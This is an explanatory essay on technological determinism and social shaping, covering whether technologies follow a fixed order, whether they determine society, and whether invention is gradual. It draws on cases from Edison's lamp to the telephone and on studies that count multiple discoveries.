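# Technological Determinism and Social Shaping: Whether Technologies Follow Fixed Paths and Whether Innovation Comes Gradually

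## Three separate questions about technology and history

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, or that it determines the form of society, or both. Its main rival, social shaping, is the view that choices, interests and institutions influence which technologies people make, what form those technologies take, and how people use them. Historians, sociologists and economists have argued over the two views since the nineteenth century. Most accounts start with a line from Karl Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), in which the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist.

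The economist Robert Heilbroner returned to that line 120 years later in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) and pointed out that it raises two questions. The first is what explains the mills themselves, including why steam came after the hand-mill and whether the order could have been different. The second is how a mill could "give" anyone a society. A third question, whether technology advances by small steps or sudden breaks, is usually discussed alongside these two.

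The three questions are about order, society and pace. People often treat them as one because a yes to one seems to support the others, but it mostly doesn't.

### Whether technologies come in a fixed order

Heilbroner thought technologies follow a fixed path, with technical progress moving along "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot reach the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered the steam-mill, or nuclear power before it has lived through electricity. He applied this claim only to societies that want to develop their methods of production, and granted that many do not.

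Heilbroner acknowledged that the evidence was thin. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that inventors work along one frontier of knowledge. Advances also look incremental, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Finally, scientists seem able to predict, in general terms, what technology will be capable of in twenty-five or even fifty years.

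Heilbroner also gave a mechanism, which is the better part of his argument. People can build a machine only if someone understands how it would work and the workshops of the time can make it. James Watt and Matthew Boulton knew how their steam engine should work but struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner described Charles Babbage's calculating machine as "born too soon". A new kind of machine also requires many other industries to adapt their products to it. This takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital, which accumulates slowly.

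All of this shows that some developments must come before others, but not that only one development can come next.

In their *Introductory essay* to the collection *The Social Shaping of Technology*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999) describe cases in which technologies developed differently from similar starting points. After the Second World War, American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 missile but developed significantly different missiles. The Americans had actual V-2s and most of the design team, while the Soviets built replicas with help from some of the designers. In chemicals, the German firm I.G. Farben moved from synthetic ammonia to wood alcohol to gasoline made from coal. The American firm Du Pont took up ammonia and wood alcohol but stopped there, although the German sequence looks like a technique unfolding by itself. Germany's government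 wanted wartime independence from foreign raw materials, and Du Pont worked in a very different setting.

Someone who thinks technologies develop in a fixed order can fairly answer that both superpowers still ended up with ballistic missiles. Much of this disagreement depends on how specifically one describes the technology. Long-range rockets of some kind may be very hard to avoid, even if any particular rocket could have been avoided.

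### Whether technology determines society

Here Heilbroner claimed less than Marx had. He argued that a production technology requires a particular kind of labour force and supervision. The hand-mill went with skilled craftsmen who worked varied hours at home or in small shops. The steam-mill needed less skilled workers who came to the factory and kept the machine's timetable, and managers to oversee them. These requirements do not determine who owns the mill. The Soviet Union called itself socialist on a technical base much like that of old-fashioned capitalism, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Heilbroner predicted that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to say whether they would work for capitalists or commissars.

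Even that modest version must be applied with care. Heilbroner quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan on engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, although women worked in Japanese offices with little help from typewriters. Heilbroner added that designers fit machines to the wages and schooling of the available workers, so society also shapes machines.

Heilbroner called this qualified position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James. *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, later made the contrast between hard and soft determinism standard. Hard determinism is the view that the power to change society lies in the technology itself, so the same device has the same effect everywhere. Soft determinism is the view that technology strongly influences society, but works through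 economic, political and cultural conditions, so its effects vary with them. A hard determinist can say that the stirrup produced feudalism, while a soft determinist has to ask why it might have done so among the Franks but did not in Anglo-Saxon England.

MacKenzie and Wajcman treat the questions about order and society differently. They think determinism is partly true as a theory of society, since technology affects how people live together, but they reject it as a theory of where technology comes from. These positions are consistent because people can design a technology to have large effects. They cite the political theorist Langdon Winner, who claimed that the New York builder Robert Moses designed road systems to help some kinds of people travel and to hinder others. Winner's claim remains an allegation, but if it is true, Moses's design choices shaped the city through its roads.

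### Whether change comes gradually or in breaks

Gradualism is the claim that innovations emerge from many small contributions over time and not from single breaks. Anyone who wants to test it has to decide what to put a date on. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter distinguish invention, the first making of a device or process that works; innovation, its first commercial or practical use; and diffusion, the spread of the technology into use after that. (In looser talk, including the definition of gradualism just given, "innovation" means the whole business.)

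Long gaps can separate a technology's invention, first practical use and widespread adoption. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, some seventeen centuries before anyone ran a mill on steam. The jet engine developed much faster, but it still has no single date. Frank Whittle patented a turbojet in 1930. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, air forces took jets into combat in 1944, jet airline service began in 1952, and jets came to dominate long-distance passenger travel only in the 1960s. Historians could therefore correctly date the "jet revolution" to years decades apart, depending on whether they mean the idea, its military use or its commercial use.

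People can also disagree about how sudden the turbojet was. A pilot who changed from propellers to jets saw a break. The historian Edward Constant, whose study MacKenzie and Wajcman use, traced the turbojet back through a long tradition of work on water and gas turbines, in which it looks like one more step. Both descriptions are accurate because the first is about aircraft and the second about turbines.

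Heilbroner treated the absence of leaps in technology as evidence that it develops in a fixed order. MacKenzie and Wajcman agree that new devices mostly come from patient modification of old ones, but they do not conclude that the order is fixed. Their position is stronger, because innovation can be gradual even when many different small steps are available. The V-2's descendants, for example, diverged through small modifications.

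Electricity supply also developed gradually and left room for choice. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who wrote a doctoral thesis on determinism and later joined Google DeepMind, described the British case in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Britain kept local power stations for decades, until the extra cost became too high. The historian Thomas Hughes thought this arrangement suited British ideas of democracy.

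Change can also be sudden and hard to avoid. In 1853 American steamships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan, which had limited its contact with the outside world for some two centuries, and within about fifteen years the old regime there had fallen. The sudden change was in diffusion, since steamships were already decades old. A technology can arrive abruptly while its design remains open. The first nuclear reactor ran in 1942, four years after the discovery of fission, yet MacKenzie and Wajcman note that governments' wish for bomb material and independent energy supplies shaped much of the design of early power reactors.

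### What "determinist" and "social shaping" cover

Technological determinism is mostly a critic's term, and hardly anyone calls themselves a determinist. In *Technology affects us*, the writer David Weinberger (2015) compared the label to "wild-eyed socialist", a name people seldom give themselves, before accepting a moderate version of it. Dafoe, who began a doctorate at Cornell hoping to explain long-run patterns in technology, recalled hearing there that determinism was a straw man that nobody serious defended.

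Nor do the critics agree on what they are criticising. The historian and sociologist Cyrus Mody observed that scholars spent the decade from 1985 to 1995 splitting determinism into strands and naming them; Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, settled for a two-part definition from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker that matches the questions of order and of society. The best-known sorting is by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, a contributor to Smith and Marx's volume, who found three different ideas under the one word:

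- In the norm-based sense, a society has come to pursue efficiency and productivity for their own sake, and its technical practice no longer answers to political or ethical values.
- In the law-like sense, which Bimber called nomological, technology causes social arrangements, much as a physical cause produces its effect.
- In the unintended-consequences sense, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or controls.

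Bimber argued that only the law-like sense counts as technological determinism. He excluded the norm-based sense because its cause is a set of human attitudes rather than technology, and the sense based on unforeseen effects because those may be a matter of chance. He also held that "technology" has to mean physical artefacts, since a definition that includes methods of organising production makes society part of the supposed cause. This strict version is close to hard determinism, and historians of technology who hold it are difficult to find. Mody summarised the volume's answer to its title question as "not really".

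Refuting the law-like sense of technological determinism, though, does not refute many other claims about technology's effects, including everything Heilbroner said about labour forces and most of what people mean when they say that a machine changed their town.

"Social shaping" is also a loose term, and its schools disagree about what may count as an explanation. The philosopher Philip Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, distinguished them roughly as follows. Suppose one engine design has beaten another. Strong social constructivists will not explain the win by saying that the engine worked better, because they think groups of people negotiated and agreed on what "worked better" means. Mild constructivists, among whom Brey placed MacKenzie and Wajcman, accept that engines have real properties and study how social factors affected which properties they got. Actor-network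 theorists, such as Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, treat people, devices and natural forces alike as actors, so the engine itself can be among the actors that brought about its success. An argument against strong constructivism may therefore not apply to the mild kind.

The choice of view has practical consequences, which is partly why the debate is heated. MacKenzie and Wajcman worry that people who think technology simply changes will ask how to adapt to it and never how to steer it. Dafoe answers that people who want to steer it need to know where the system will resist, or they will waste their effort. Some historians have instead asked when and why people argue that technology drives history. Mody took this approach to nanotechnology, whose promoters spoke of an inevitable revolution and so helped recruit the people and institutions that could make one plausible. Technology and Society's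 *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with the same idea, that belief in determinism has effects whether or not determinism is true.

### What would count as evidence

The evidence has to come from comparisons that happen to exist in the historical record, because nobody can rerun the nineteenth century without James Watt. Each question requires a different kind of comparison.

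The ideal test of whether technologies follow a fixed order would be several societies that developed technology without contact. Heilbroner, who knew of no empirical studies of the question, pointed to the roughly parallel growth of science in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West. But Arab scholars read the Greeks and Europeans read both, so these are not four independent trials. Cases of two people separately inventing the same thing are more common, and they can show that an invention did not depend on one person. They are weaker evidence about whether it depended on a culture, since the two inventors often shared one. Other useful evidence comes from different groups that start from the same device, as the missile engineers did, and from societies that try hard to refuse a technology, whether or not they succeed.

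To test whether technology shapes society, one would ideally hold the technology constant and vary the setting, or the reverse. The stirrup in England tests whether a device is sufficient to produce a social order, and Gilfillan's Japanese offices test whether a device is necessary. Neither kind of test cleanly isolates the effect of technology, because societies adopt the technologies that suit them and then alter them. A machine and a social order may therefore appear together without the machine having caused the order.

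Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions also vary with the scale they study. Those who study particular firms and decisions tend to find choice, while those who study long-run trends tend to find something nearer determinism. Engineers' letters record decisions that a curve of transport speeds over two centuries leaves out. Findings at one scale do not refute findings at the other, though scholars have often treated them as if they did.

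Pace is the easiest of the three to measure. Speeds, costs, yields and numbers in use are recorded, and if a series goes back far enough before an event, one can check whether the event stands out from the trend. The result can still depend on which series is chosen. For the jet engine, the top speed of aircraft, the share of passengers who flew by jet and the efficiency of turbines can each show a different pace of change.

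## 1847 to 1954: invention as the sum of many people's small steps

People argued that technology advances by small steps long before anyone had data to test the idea. Several of the writers who developed it, starting with Marx, have also been called determinists by later scholars.

### Marx and the history nobody had written

The hand-mill remark comes from *The Poverty of Philosophy*, in which Marx accused the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon of treating economic categories as timeless ideas. Marx replied that people make their social relations just as they make linen. When they acquire new means of production, they change how they earn a living, and their social relations change too. The two mills illustrate this, but Marx did not explain there where the mills came from.

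He did so twenty years later, in *Capital Volume One* (1867). Marx dated the start of the industrial revolution to John Wyatt's spinning machine of 1735, but added in a footnote that people had used cruder spinning machines before, probably first in Italy. Nobody had yet written a critical history of technology, but Marx wrote that one would show how few eighteenth-century inventions were "the work of a single individual".

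In the surrounding chapter, Marx described the power-loom as a modified version of the ancient loom. He thought inventors such as Richard Arkwright and James Watt could get their machines built only because older workshops had trained so many skilled mechanics. The cotton industry also learned from earlier English experiments with wool. Marx still credited Watt with genius for describing the steam engine, in a 1784 patent, as a power source for industry in general.

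The same chapter is hard to reconcile with the remark about the mills. Marx wrote that steam engines had existed since the late seventeenth century without causing an industrial revolution, and that the new working machines came first and made a better engine necessary. He also thought that legal limits on the working day pushed factory owners to improve their machinery. In these passages, owners and lawmakers help to explain the technology.

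Scholars disagree about whether Marx was a determinist. The philosopher William Shaw thinks he was. *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (Shaw, 1979) collected passages from across Marx's career in which the "relations of production", meaning how people work together and who owns what, change to suit the "productive forces". On Shaw's reading, people do not want to give up productive gains, so they eventually replace forms of ownership that hold production back. Shaw granted that ownership also affects production, but thought that for Marx the productive forces are decisive in the long run.

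MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, answered that a strong determinist must also believe technology develops by its own logic, which Marx's account of the factory contradicts. Marx's productive forces also include workers' skills and knowledge, so people make history as much as machines do. Shaw had already conceded that the productive forces include skills, and for that reason called "technological determinism" a slight misnomer.

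Shaw and MacKenzie can both be right, because Shaw is mostly defending a claim about society, while MacKenzie mostly disputes an account of where machines come from. Shaw even opened his article with a sentence from the footnote on Wyatt. Marx evidently saw no conflict between believing that invention is collective and that production shapes social life. He may also have had a political reason to stress collective invention. In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, Matteo Pasquinelli argues that Marx disliked how earlier socialists celebrated the gifted artisan, and deliberately replaced him with the "collective worker".

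### Veblen's common stock and Ogburn's lag

The American economist Thorstein Veblen turned Marx's footnote into a general theory. He wrote in 1914 that technology is "an affair of the collectivity, not a creative achievement of individuals". He accepted that every improvement starts with a particular person, but argued that this person has learned the craft from others, can only alter what the community already knows, and has no effect unless others take up the change. Each addition is also tiny compared with what the community inherited. Veblen concluded that a small community that loses many of its members will lose some of its techniques too.

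Veblen also believed that machines shape people. He thought factory work, clocks and railway timetables trained everyone to think in terms of impersonal cause and effect. He reversed the proverb and called invention the mother of necessity, because once some firms had typewriters and telephones, their competitors could not do without them.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter took nearly the opposite view of innovation. *Veblen, Schumpeter and Technology* (Gürkan, 2019) compares him with Veblen. Schumpeter's hero is the entrepreneur, who carries out "new combinations" and breaks with routine. He called doing something new and doing something customary "as different as making a road and walking along it". Veblen had a much darker view of businessmen. He thought that by the late nineteenth century the "captain of industry" who understood machines had given way to a "captain of finance"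 who profited without improving production, and sometimes by obstructing it.

Veblen and Schumpeter conflict less about the pace of innovation than they seem to, because Veblen described how know-how builds up and Schumpeter described its first use in business. Know-how can accumulate for decades before one firm uses it to ruin its competitors within a few years.

The sociologist William Ogburn tried to explain why inventions accumulate faster and faster. Most inventions combine things that already exist, so a larger stock of inventions allows more combinations. Ten elements can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. The short account *William Fielding Ogburn* notes that this growth tends to be exponential. Ogburn's example was the telegraph, whose inventors already had batteries, coils and circuits. Its code and sounding device also had forerunners in the alphabet and the electric bell.

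Ogburn accepted that inventors are unusually able, but he argued that the distribution of inborn ability in a population hardly changes over a few centuries, so it cannot explain why some periods produce many more inventions than others. The list of duplicate inventions he published with Dorothy Thomas in 1922 supported the same conclusion.

Ogburn's best-known idea is cultural lag, the delay before laws, customs and institutions adjust to new machines. He developed it in detail using industrial accidents in the United States. When most people farmed or worked by hand, accidents were few, and the rule that injured workers had to prove their employer at fault did little harm. Factories and railways made accidents common. Meanwhile, the courts had given employers strong defences, such as arguing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job or that a fellow worker had caused the injury.

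By 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. States did not begin passing lasting compensation laws, which paid injured workers without a lawsuit, until around 1910. By January 1922 all but six of the 48 states had one. If industry was already dangerous enough in 1870 to justify such laws, the lag was about forty years.

That "if" matters because someone has to decide when a law was due and which law was right. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, as Ogburn knew, so machines alone did not determine when such laws were passed. He blamed part of the American delay on class, because workers suffered the accidents while employers who would have to pay had a say in the laws. He also accepted that customs sometimes change before machines do, but he thought that most change in his own time started with machines, an assumption that the word "lag"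 makes easy to miss.

### Gilfillan's ship and Usher's act of insight

In *Inventing the Ship* (1935), the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan traced the ship's development over thousands of years, from the floating log to the rotor ship, a 1920s vessel that used tall spinning cylinders to catch the wind. In a companion book, *The Sociology of Invention*, he described an important invention as "a perpetual accretion of little details", with no clear beginning or end.

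The steamboat shows what he meant. Americans usually credit Robert Fulton with inventing it, and his boat began running between New York and Albany in 1807. But John Fitch had run a passenger steamboat on the Delaware River in 1790, and William Symmington's *Charlotte Dundas* towed barges on a Scottish canal in 1803. Fulton bought his engine from Boulton and Watt. Ocean steamers then needed iron hulls, screw propellers and engines that burned less coal, which shipbuilders spent much of the century developing.

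A long chain of details does not show that every link was equally easy. The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher pressed this point in *A History of Mechanical Inventions*, which he published in 1929 and revised in 1954. He rejected the idea that invention depends on rare geniuses who receive inspiration. He also rejected what he called the mechanistic view, in which inventions come when they are due and the individual hardly matters. Usher placed Gilfillan near that end. His own theory, "cumulative synthesis", has four steps:

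- Someone perceives a problem, usually a need that existing methods meet badly.
- Events set the stage by bringing together the materials and knowledge that a solution requires.
- Someone has the act of insight and sees how these things fit together.
- Inventors revise the solution critically until it works well in practice.

Usher drew on the work of a psychologist of his day, Wolfgang Köhler, who had found that a chimpanzee was more likely to use a stick to reach fruit when it could see both at once. Setting the stage in this way makes an insight more likely, but the chimpanzee still has to realize that the stick can reach the fruit. For Usher, invention is cumulative because many small syntheses feed into larger ones.

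The theory is hard to test, since a historian can always find a problem and an insight in hindsight. But a historian who uses it has to ask what was missing at each date, which is a better question than who came first.

### The incandescent lamp

Thomas Edison's lamp is a good case for asking whether an invention is the sum of many people's small steps. In the 1870s the available electric light was the arc lamp, which suited streets and large halls but was far too bright for a living room. Inventors knew that a thin conductor glows when a current heats it, but they struggled to keep it glowing without melting or burning it.

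The historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel listed inventors of incandescent lamps before Edison in *Edison's Electric Light* (1986). Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), says their list has 23 inventors and calls Edison the very last "first" inventor of the electric light. The table gives some of the better-known earlier attempts.

| Date | Inventor | What glowed | What was missing |
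|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Humphry Davy | Platinum strip in air | A lasting light, and a cheap conductor |
| 1841 | Frederick de Moleyns | Platinum and powdered charcoal in a partial vacuum | A clean bulb, since carbon blackened the glass |
| 1845 | John W. Starr | Carbon strip in a vacuum | Time to develop it, since Starr died the next year |
| 1860 | Joseph Swan | Carbonised paper in a partial vacuum | A good vacuum, and current from something cheaper than batteries |
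| 1874 | Henry Woodward and Mathew Evans | Carbon rod in nitrogen | Investors; they later sold their patent rights to Edison |
| 1878 | William Sawyer and Albon Man | Carbon in nitrogen | Long life and high resistance |

By the time Edison began work on the light bulb in the autumn of 1878, other people had supplied some of the missing pieces, a step Usher called setting the stage. Hermann Sprengel had invented a mercury pump in 1865 that could remove much more air from a bulb, and practical generators had come onto the market in the 1870s.

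The insight was that a lamp with higher resistance loses a smaller share of the energy in the wire that feeds it. If the wire has resistance *r* and the lamp has resistance *R*, the wire wastes *r*/(*r* + *R*) of the energy. A 1-ohm wire wastes half the energy with a 1-ohm lamp, but about 1 per cent with a 100-ohm lamp. Thicker wire would also have cut the waste, but copper was expensive, and lighting a whole district would have taken an enormous amount of it. Most earlier carbon lamps used thick rods with low resistance. Edison and his mathematician, Francis Upton, concluded from the prices of copper and gas light that they needed a thin, high-resistance filament.

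Edison's team spent a year testing platinum filaments. In October 1879 a carbonised cotton thread burned in a high vacuum for more than half a day, and in 1880 the team moved to bamboo, which could last more than a thousand hours. Usher called this stage of invention critical revision, and here it required a laboratory of glassblowers, machinists and testers.

Edison then had to build the rest of the system around the lamp. His Pearl Street station, which opened in lower Manhattan in September 1882, needed new generators, underground mains, fuses, sockets and meters. He copied much of the plan from the gas companies, which already piped gas for lighting under the street from a central works.

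Edison did not invent the electric lamp, but he was more than the last in a series of inventors. Swan showed a carbon lamp in Newcastle months before Edison's cotton-thread lamp, but Swan's still used a low-resistance rod. In England in 1878, St George Lane-Fox patented a high-resistance scheme similar to Edison's, but he lacked the money and staff that Edison had to make all the parts work together. Kelly concludes that the electric bulb was inevitable but its particular form, a bamboo filament in a vacuum, was not. The 23 predecessors are good evidence that someone would have made a bulb, but weaker evidence that someone would have lit part of a city with it by 1882.

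### Basalla, Lemley and the defence of the inventor

The historian George Basalla made the fullest later case for continuity in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), arguing that every new artefact descends from an older one. Eli Whitney's cotton gin descended from a roller gin long used in India, barbed wire imitated thorn hedges, and the transistor drew partly on the crystal detectors in early radios. Basalla rejected the idea that great inventions "precipitately burst upon the scenes" (quoted in Gürkan).

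Basalla also explained why people believe in breaks. They forget or hide the earlier devices, turn inventors into heroes, and mistake a sudden change in society for a sudden change in the machine. This explains a good deal, but it is almost too easy to find ancestors for an invention. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), allowed for "macroinventions", radical ideas without clear parents, and counted the hot-air balloon among them. Basalla could answer that paper bags and fires had existed long before the balloon. The two sides then disagree mostly about how much novelty a new combination must contain to count as a break.

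The law professor Mark Lemley brought the argument into patent policy with "The Myth of the Sole Inventor" (2012). He examined famous inventions, including the telephone, the aeroplane and the light bulb, and concluded that nearly all were small advances that two or more people reached at about the same time. He credited Edison mainly with finding a better filament for the bulb. Patents are supposed to reward people for inventions that society would otherwise not get. If a rival would have produced the invention soon afterwards, that justification looks weak. Lemley thought a better defence of patents was that they make inventors race.

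John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied that Lemley had the history wrong. They argued that Edison's high-resistance lamp was a real departure and that rivals had no practical equivalent before it. An American appeals court upheld Edison's patent in 1892. Howells and Katznelson also argued that the patent pushed competitors to design different lamps, so it encouraged invention as well as blocking it.

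They are right that the filament mattered for reasons besides how long it lasted. Lemley's broader point still holds, because it requires only that the rivals would have caught up before long. That seems likely for the lamp, but we would have to count cases to know how often it is true of inventions in general.

### From craftsmen to laboratories

Gilfillan and Basalla wrote about people who build on each other's work over generations and mostly never meet. Invention by a team working together is also collective, but much newer.

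In *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024), Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues traced the rise of modern invention through about 1.6 million American patents. They scanned half a million pages of patent yearbooks and linked the inventors to census records and the firms to surveys of industrial laboratories. Craftsmen dominated American invention through the nineteenth century, but teams and engineers began to replace them rapidly in the early 1920s. The new teams were made up of colleagues, whereas earlier teams had often been relatives. Firms and their laboratories account for almost all of the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945.

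American companies were at first reluctant to set up research laboratories. The head of American Bell's patent department wrote in 1885 that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". German dye makers such as BASF were already running research laboratories by then. Edison's workshop at Menlo Park was also a laboratory, but he controlled it personally, and General Electric started its own separately in 1900. Hartog and colleagues think the First World War, which cut off supplies of German chemicals and dyes, helped change American attitudes, though they do not claim to have found the cause.

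Ogburn's arithmetic may partly explain why teams became useful. As the stock of technology grows, there are more combinations to try, but each person can master a smaller share of the parts, so it helps to bring specialists together in a laboratory. The patents fit this explanation. The number of inventions that joined technologies in radically new ways began to rise sharply in the 1920s, and a disproportionate share came from laboratories, especially from teams. But women and foreign-born inventors had a much smaller part in the laboratory system, and invention concentrated again in large cities.

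Patents do not always name everyone who did the work. Edison's lamp patent names only Edison, so counting names misses some of the early teamwork. But changes in who signed patents cannot explain everything, because the census also shows inventors' occupations shifting towards engineering.

Individuals also kept inventing. John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman studied about sixty important twentieth-century inventions for *The Sources of Invention* (1958) and attributed more than half to people working largely outside corporate research. They picked notable cases, while Hartog and colleagues counted every patent, so both findings can hold. One of their cases was the jet engine. Frank Whittle patented his turbojet as a young air force officer, after the Air Ministry had shown no interest, but he needed investors, a company and a team of engineers before one ran.

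## 1922 to 2025: counting inventions made more than once

Lemley's argument depends on rivals who would have caught up. The usual evidence for such rivals is multiple invention, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out natural selection, so we would still have the theory if Darwin had died on the voyage of the *Beagle*. If most discoveries are like this one, history would produce much the same discoveries whichever scientists lived or died.

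Darwin and Wallace shared a culture, which limits what their case can prove. Both were British naturalists who had travelled in the tropics, and both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. One case also isn't enough to show whether most discoveries had a second person close to making them, so researchers have to count many.

### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made, mostly drawn from histories of science. Four observers saw sunspots in 1611, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both found the calculus, and Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered oxygen. Ogburn thought some inventions become nearly certain once their parts exist. For example, people who had boats and steam engines were very likely to build a steamboat. He also argued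 that a list of things invented only once would prove little, because people who know about an invention have no reason to invent it again. That is a fair point, but it also means that hardly any evidence could count against his view.

The entries on the list are very uneven. Ogburn and Thomas paired Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who worked on the same principle of hydrostatics some eighteen centuries later. They also paired Thomas Young with Hermann von Helmholtz on the theory of colour, although Helmholtz was extending Young's theory. Aware of the problem, they left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had contributed such different things, and they put question marks beside doubtful names. Even so, critics attacked them for being vague about what makes two ideas the same, as Michaël Bikard, who studies "idea twins", recalls in INSEAD Knowledge's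 *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, went further in 1961. He had collected 264 multiples, most of them with two discoverers. He proposed that every discovery is a potential multiple, and that singletons, his term for discoveries made only once, are the ones that need a special explanation. He called this an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

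Merton's main reason was that much duplication never reaches print. Scientists who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the work. *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats an example from Merton's article, Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished discoveries in his papers that other people made again. Scientists also hurry to publish, which makes most sense if they expect competitors. The historian John Hedley Brooke thought this was one of Merton's more plausible arguments.

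"Incorrigible" was the right word, though, because no discovery with a single discoverer could refute Merton. He could always say that others working on it had given up when they heard the news.

Merton was more careful two years later. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many people tried and failed. If twenty teams each have a one in ten chance of solving a problem and two succeed, the discovery looks inevitable. But if only four teams had tried, there would have been about a two in three chance that all of them failed. Merton warned that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" could prevent discoveries that would otherwise have been very likely. He also saw no conflict between genius and inevitability. He thought others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries,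 but that it would have taken a considerable number of them to do it.

### What chance alone would produce

The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that Merton's counts looked like the work of chance. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of the 1,000 apples on a tree at random, about 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, 184 will have two and 61 will have three. This pattern is called a Poisson distribution. Merton's counts were close to it, with 179 discoveries that had two discoverers and 51 that had three.

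If Price's model is right, multiples are common, yet more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with many missed discoveries. The psychologist Dean Simonton later reported a similar fit in a collection of more than 1,400 cases.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) disputes the Poisson fit. It reanalyses Merton's and Simonton's collections, adds 880 cases from protein research, and finds more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. We would expect this if some potential discoveries look much more promising than others and attract more researchers.

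Li and colleagues also built their own collection from citations, using the disruption index, *D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ), where *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a new paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later papers tended to cite the new paper instead of its references. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that scored above 0.2 and treated them as multiples if they had displaced the same predecessor. Papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church form one such pair, because both reworked Kurt Gödel's results on incompleteness.

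This test of sameness is generous, and so is Li and colleagues' standard for independence. They describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix independently in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had used Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that the index can also miss pairs. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, later papers that cite both lower the citing paper's score and can hide the pair. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their collection, like the older ones, contains only breakthroughs that somebody made.

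### Bell, Gray and the telephone

The telephone appears on nearly every list, though including it takes a surprising amount of judgement. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application at the US Patent Office, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor was still working on something and wanted a warning if anyone else applied to patent it. Writers disagree about who arrived first. The engineer Brian Potter puts Bell ahead by a few hours in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), while Kelly puts Gray ahead by three hours in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010).

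Bell and Gray may not have invented the same thing, and neither may have finished. Neither had yet transmitted intelligible speech. Bell's application was mostly about sending several telegraph messages along one wire, with a claim for vocal sounds near the end. Gray's caveat described a transmitter in which the speaker's voice moved a rod in a liquid and so varied an electric current, but he had not built it. On 10 March Bell spoke to his assistant through a liquid transmitter much like Gray's.

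Whether Bell and Gray worked independently is harder to judge. The patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, swore in 1886 that he had shown Gray's caveat to Bell, but he had earlier sworn otherwise, and Bell denied it. The courts upheld Bell's patent. Even if Bell never saw the caveat, he and Gray had both come to the telephone while working on the multiple telegraph, which telegraph companies badly wanted.

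Potter could not decide whether to class Gray's work as a serious attempt or only as a description. A strict historian would name one inventor of the telephone, while a more generous one would add Gray, the German teacher Philipp Reis, who sent musical tones over a wire in the 1860s, and Antonio Meucci, whose own caveat lapsed in 1874. Both choices are defensible, and the effects of such choices accumulate over a list of 150 items.

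### How often someone else gets there

Lists of multiples show that multiples happen but not how often, because nobody collected the discoveries that had only one discoverer. This is a worse problem than doubtful entries. The economist Matt Clancy pointed out this gap in *How common is independent discovery?* and assembled studies that begin with a whole population of ideas.

The oldest survey, from 1966, covered nearly 2,000 American scientists and mathematicians. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom published it as *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60 per cent said that another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once in their careers, which include many projects. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumed that respondents were, on average, halfway through their projects, which puts the chance of being beaten at about 2.5 per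 cent per project.

The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it secret for two to six months, until publication. Two teams can therefore finish the same protein without knowing about each other, and researchers can later identify these cases from the database's dates. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein did this. Clancy's figure, that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer, comes from an early version of their study.

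Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, counted projects instead. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, about 5 per cent were in a race of this kind, and a project's chance of losing one was about 3 per cent. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed estimated that chance at 27 per cent. Merton took scientists' anxiety about rivals as a sign that rivals were widespread, but in this field at least, the anxiety is a poor guide to how common they are.

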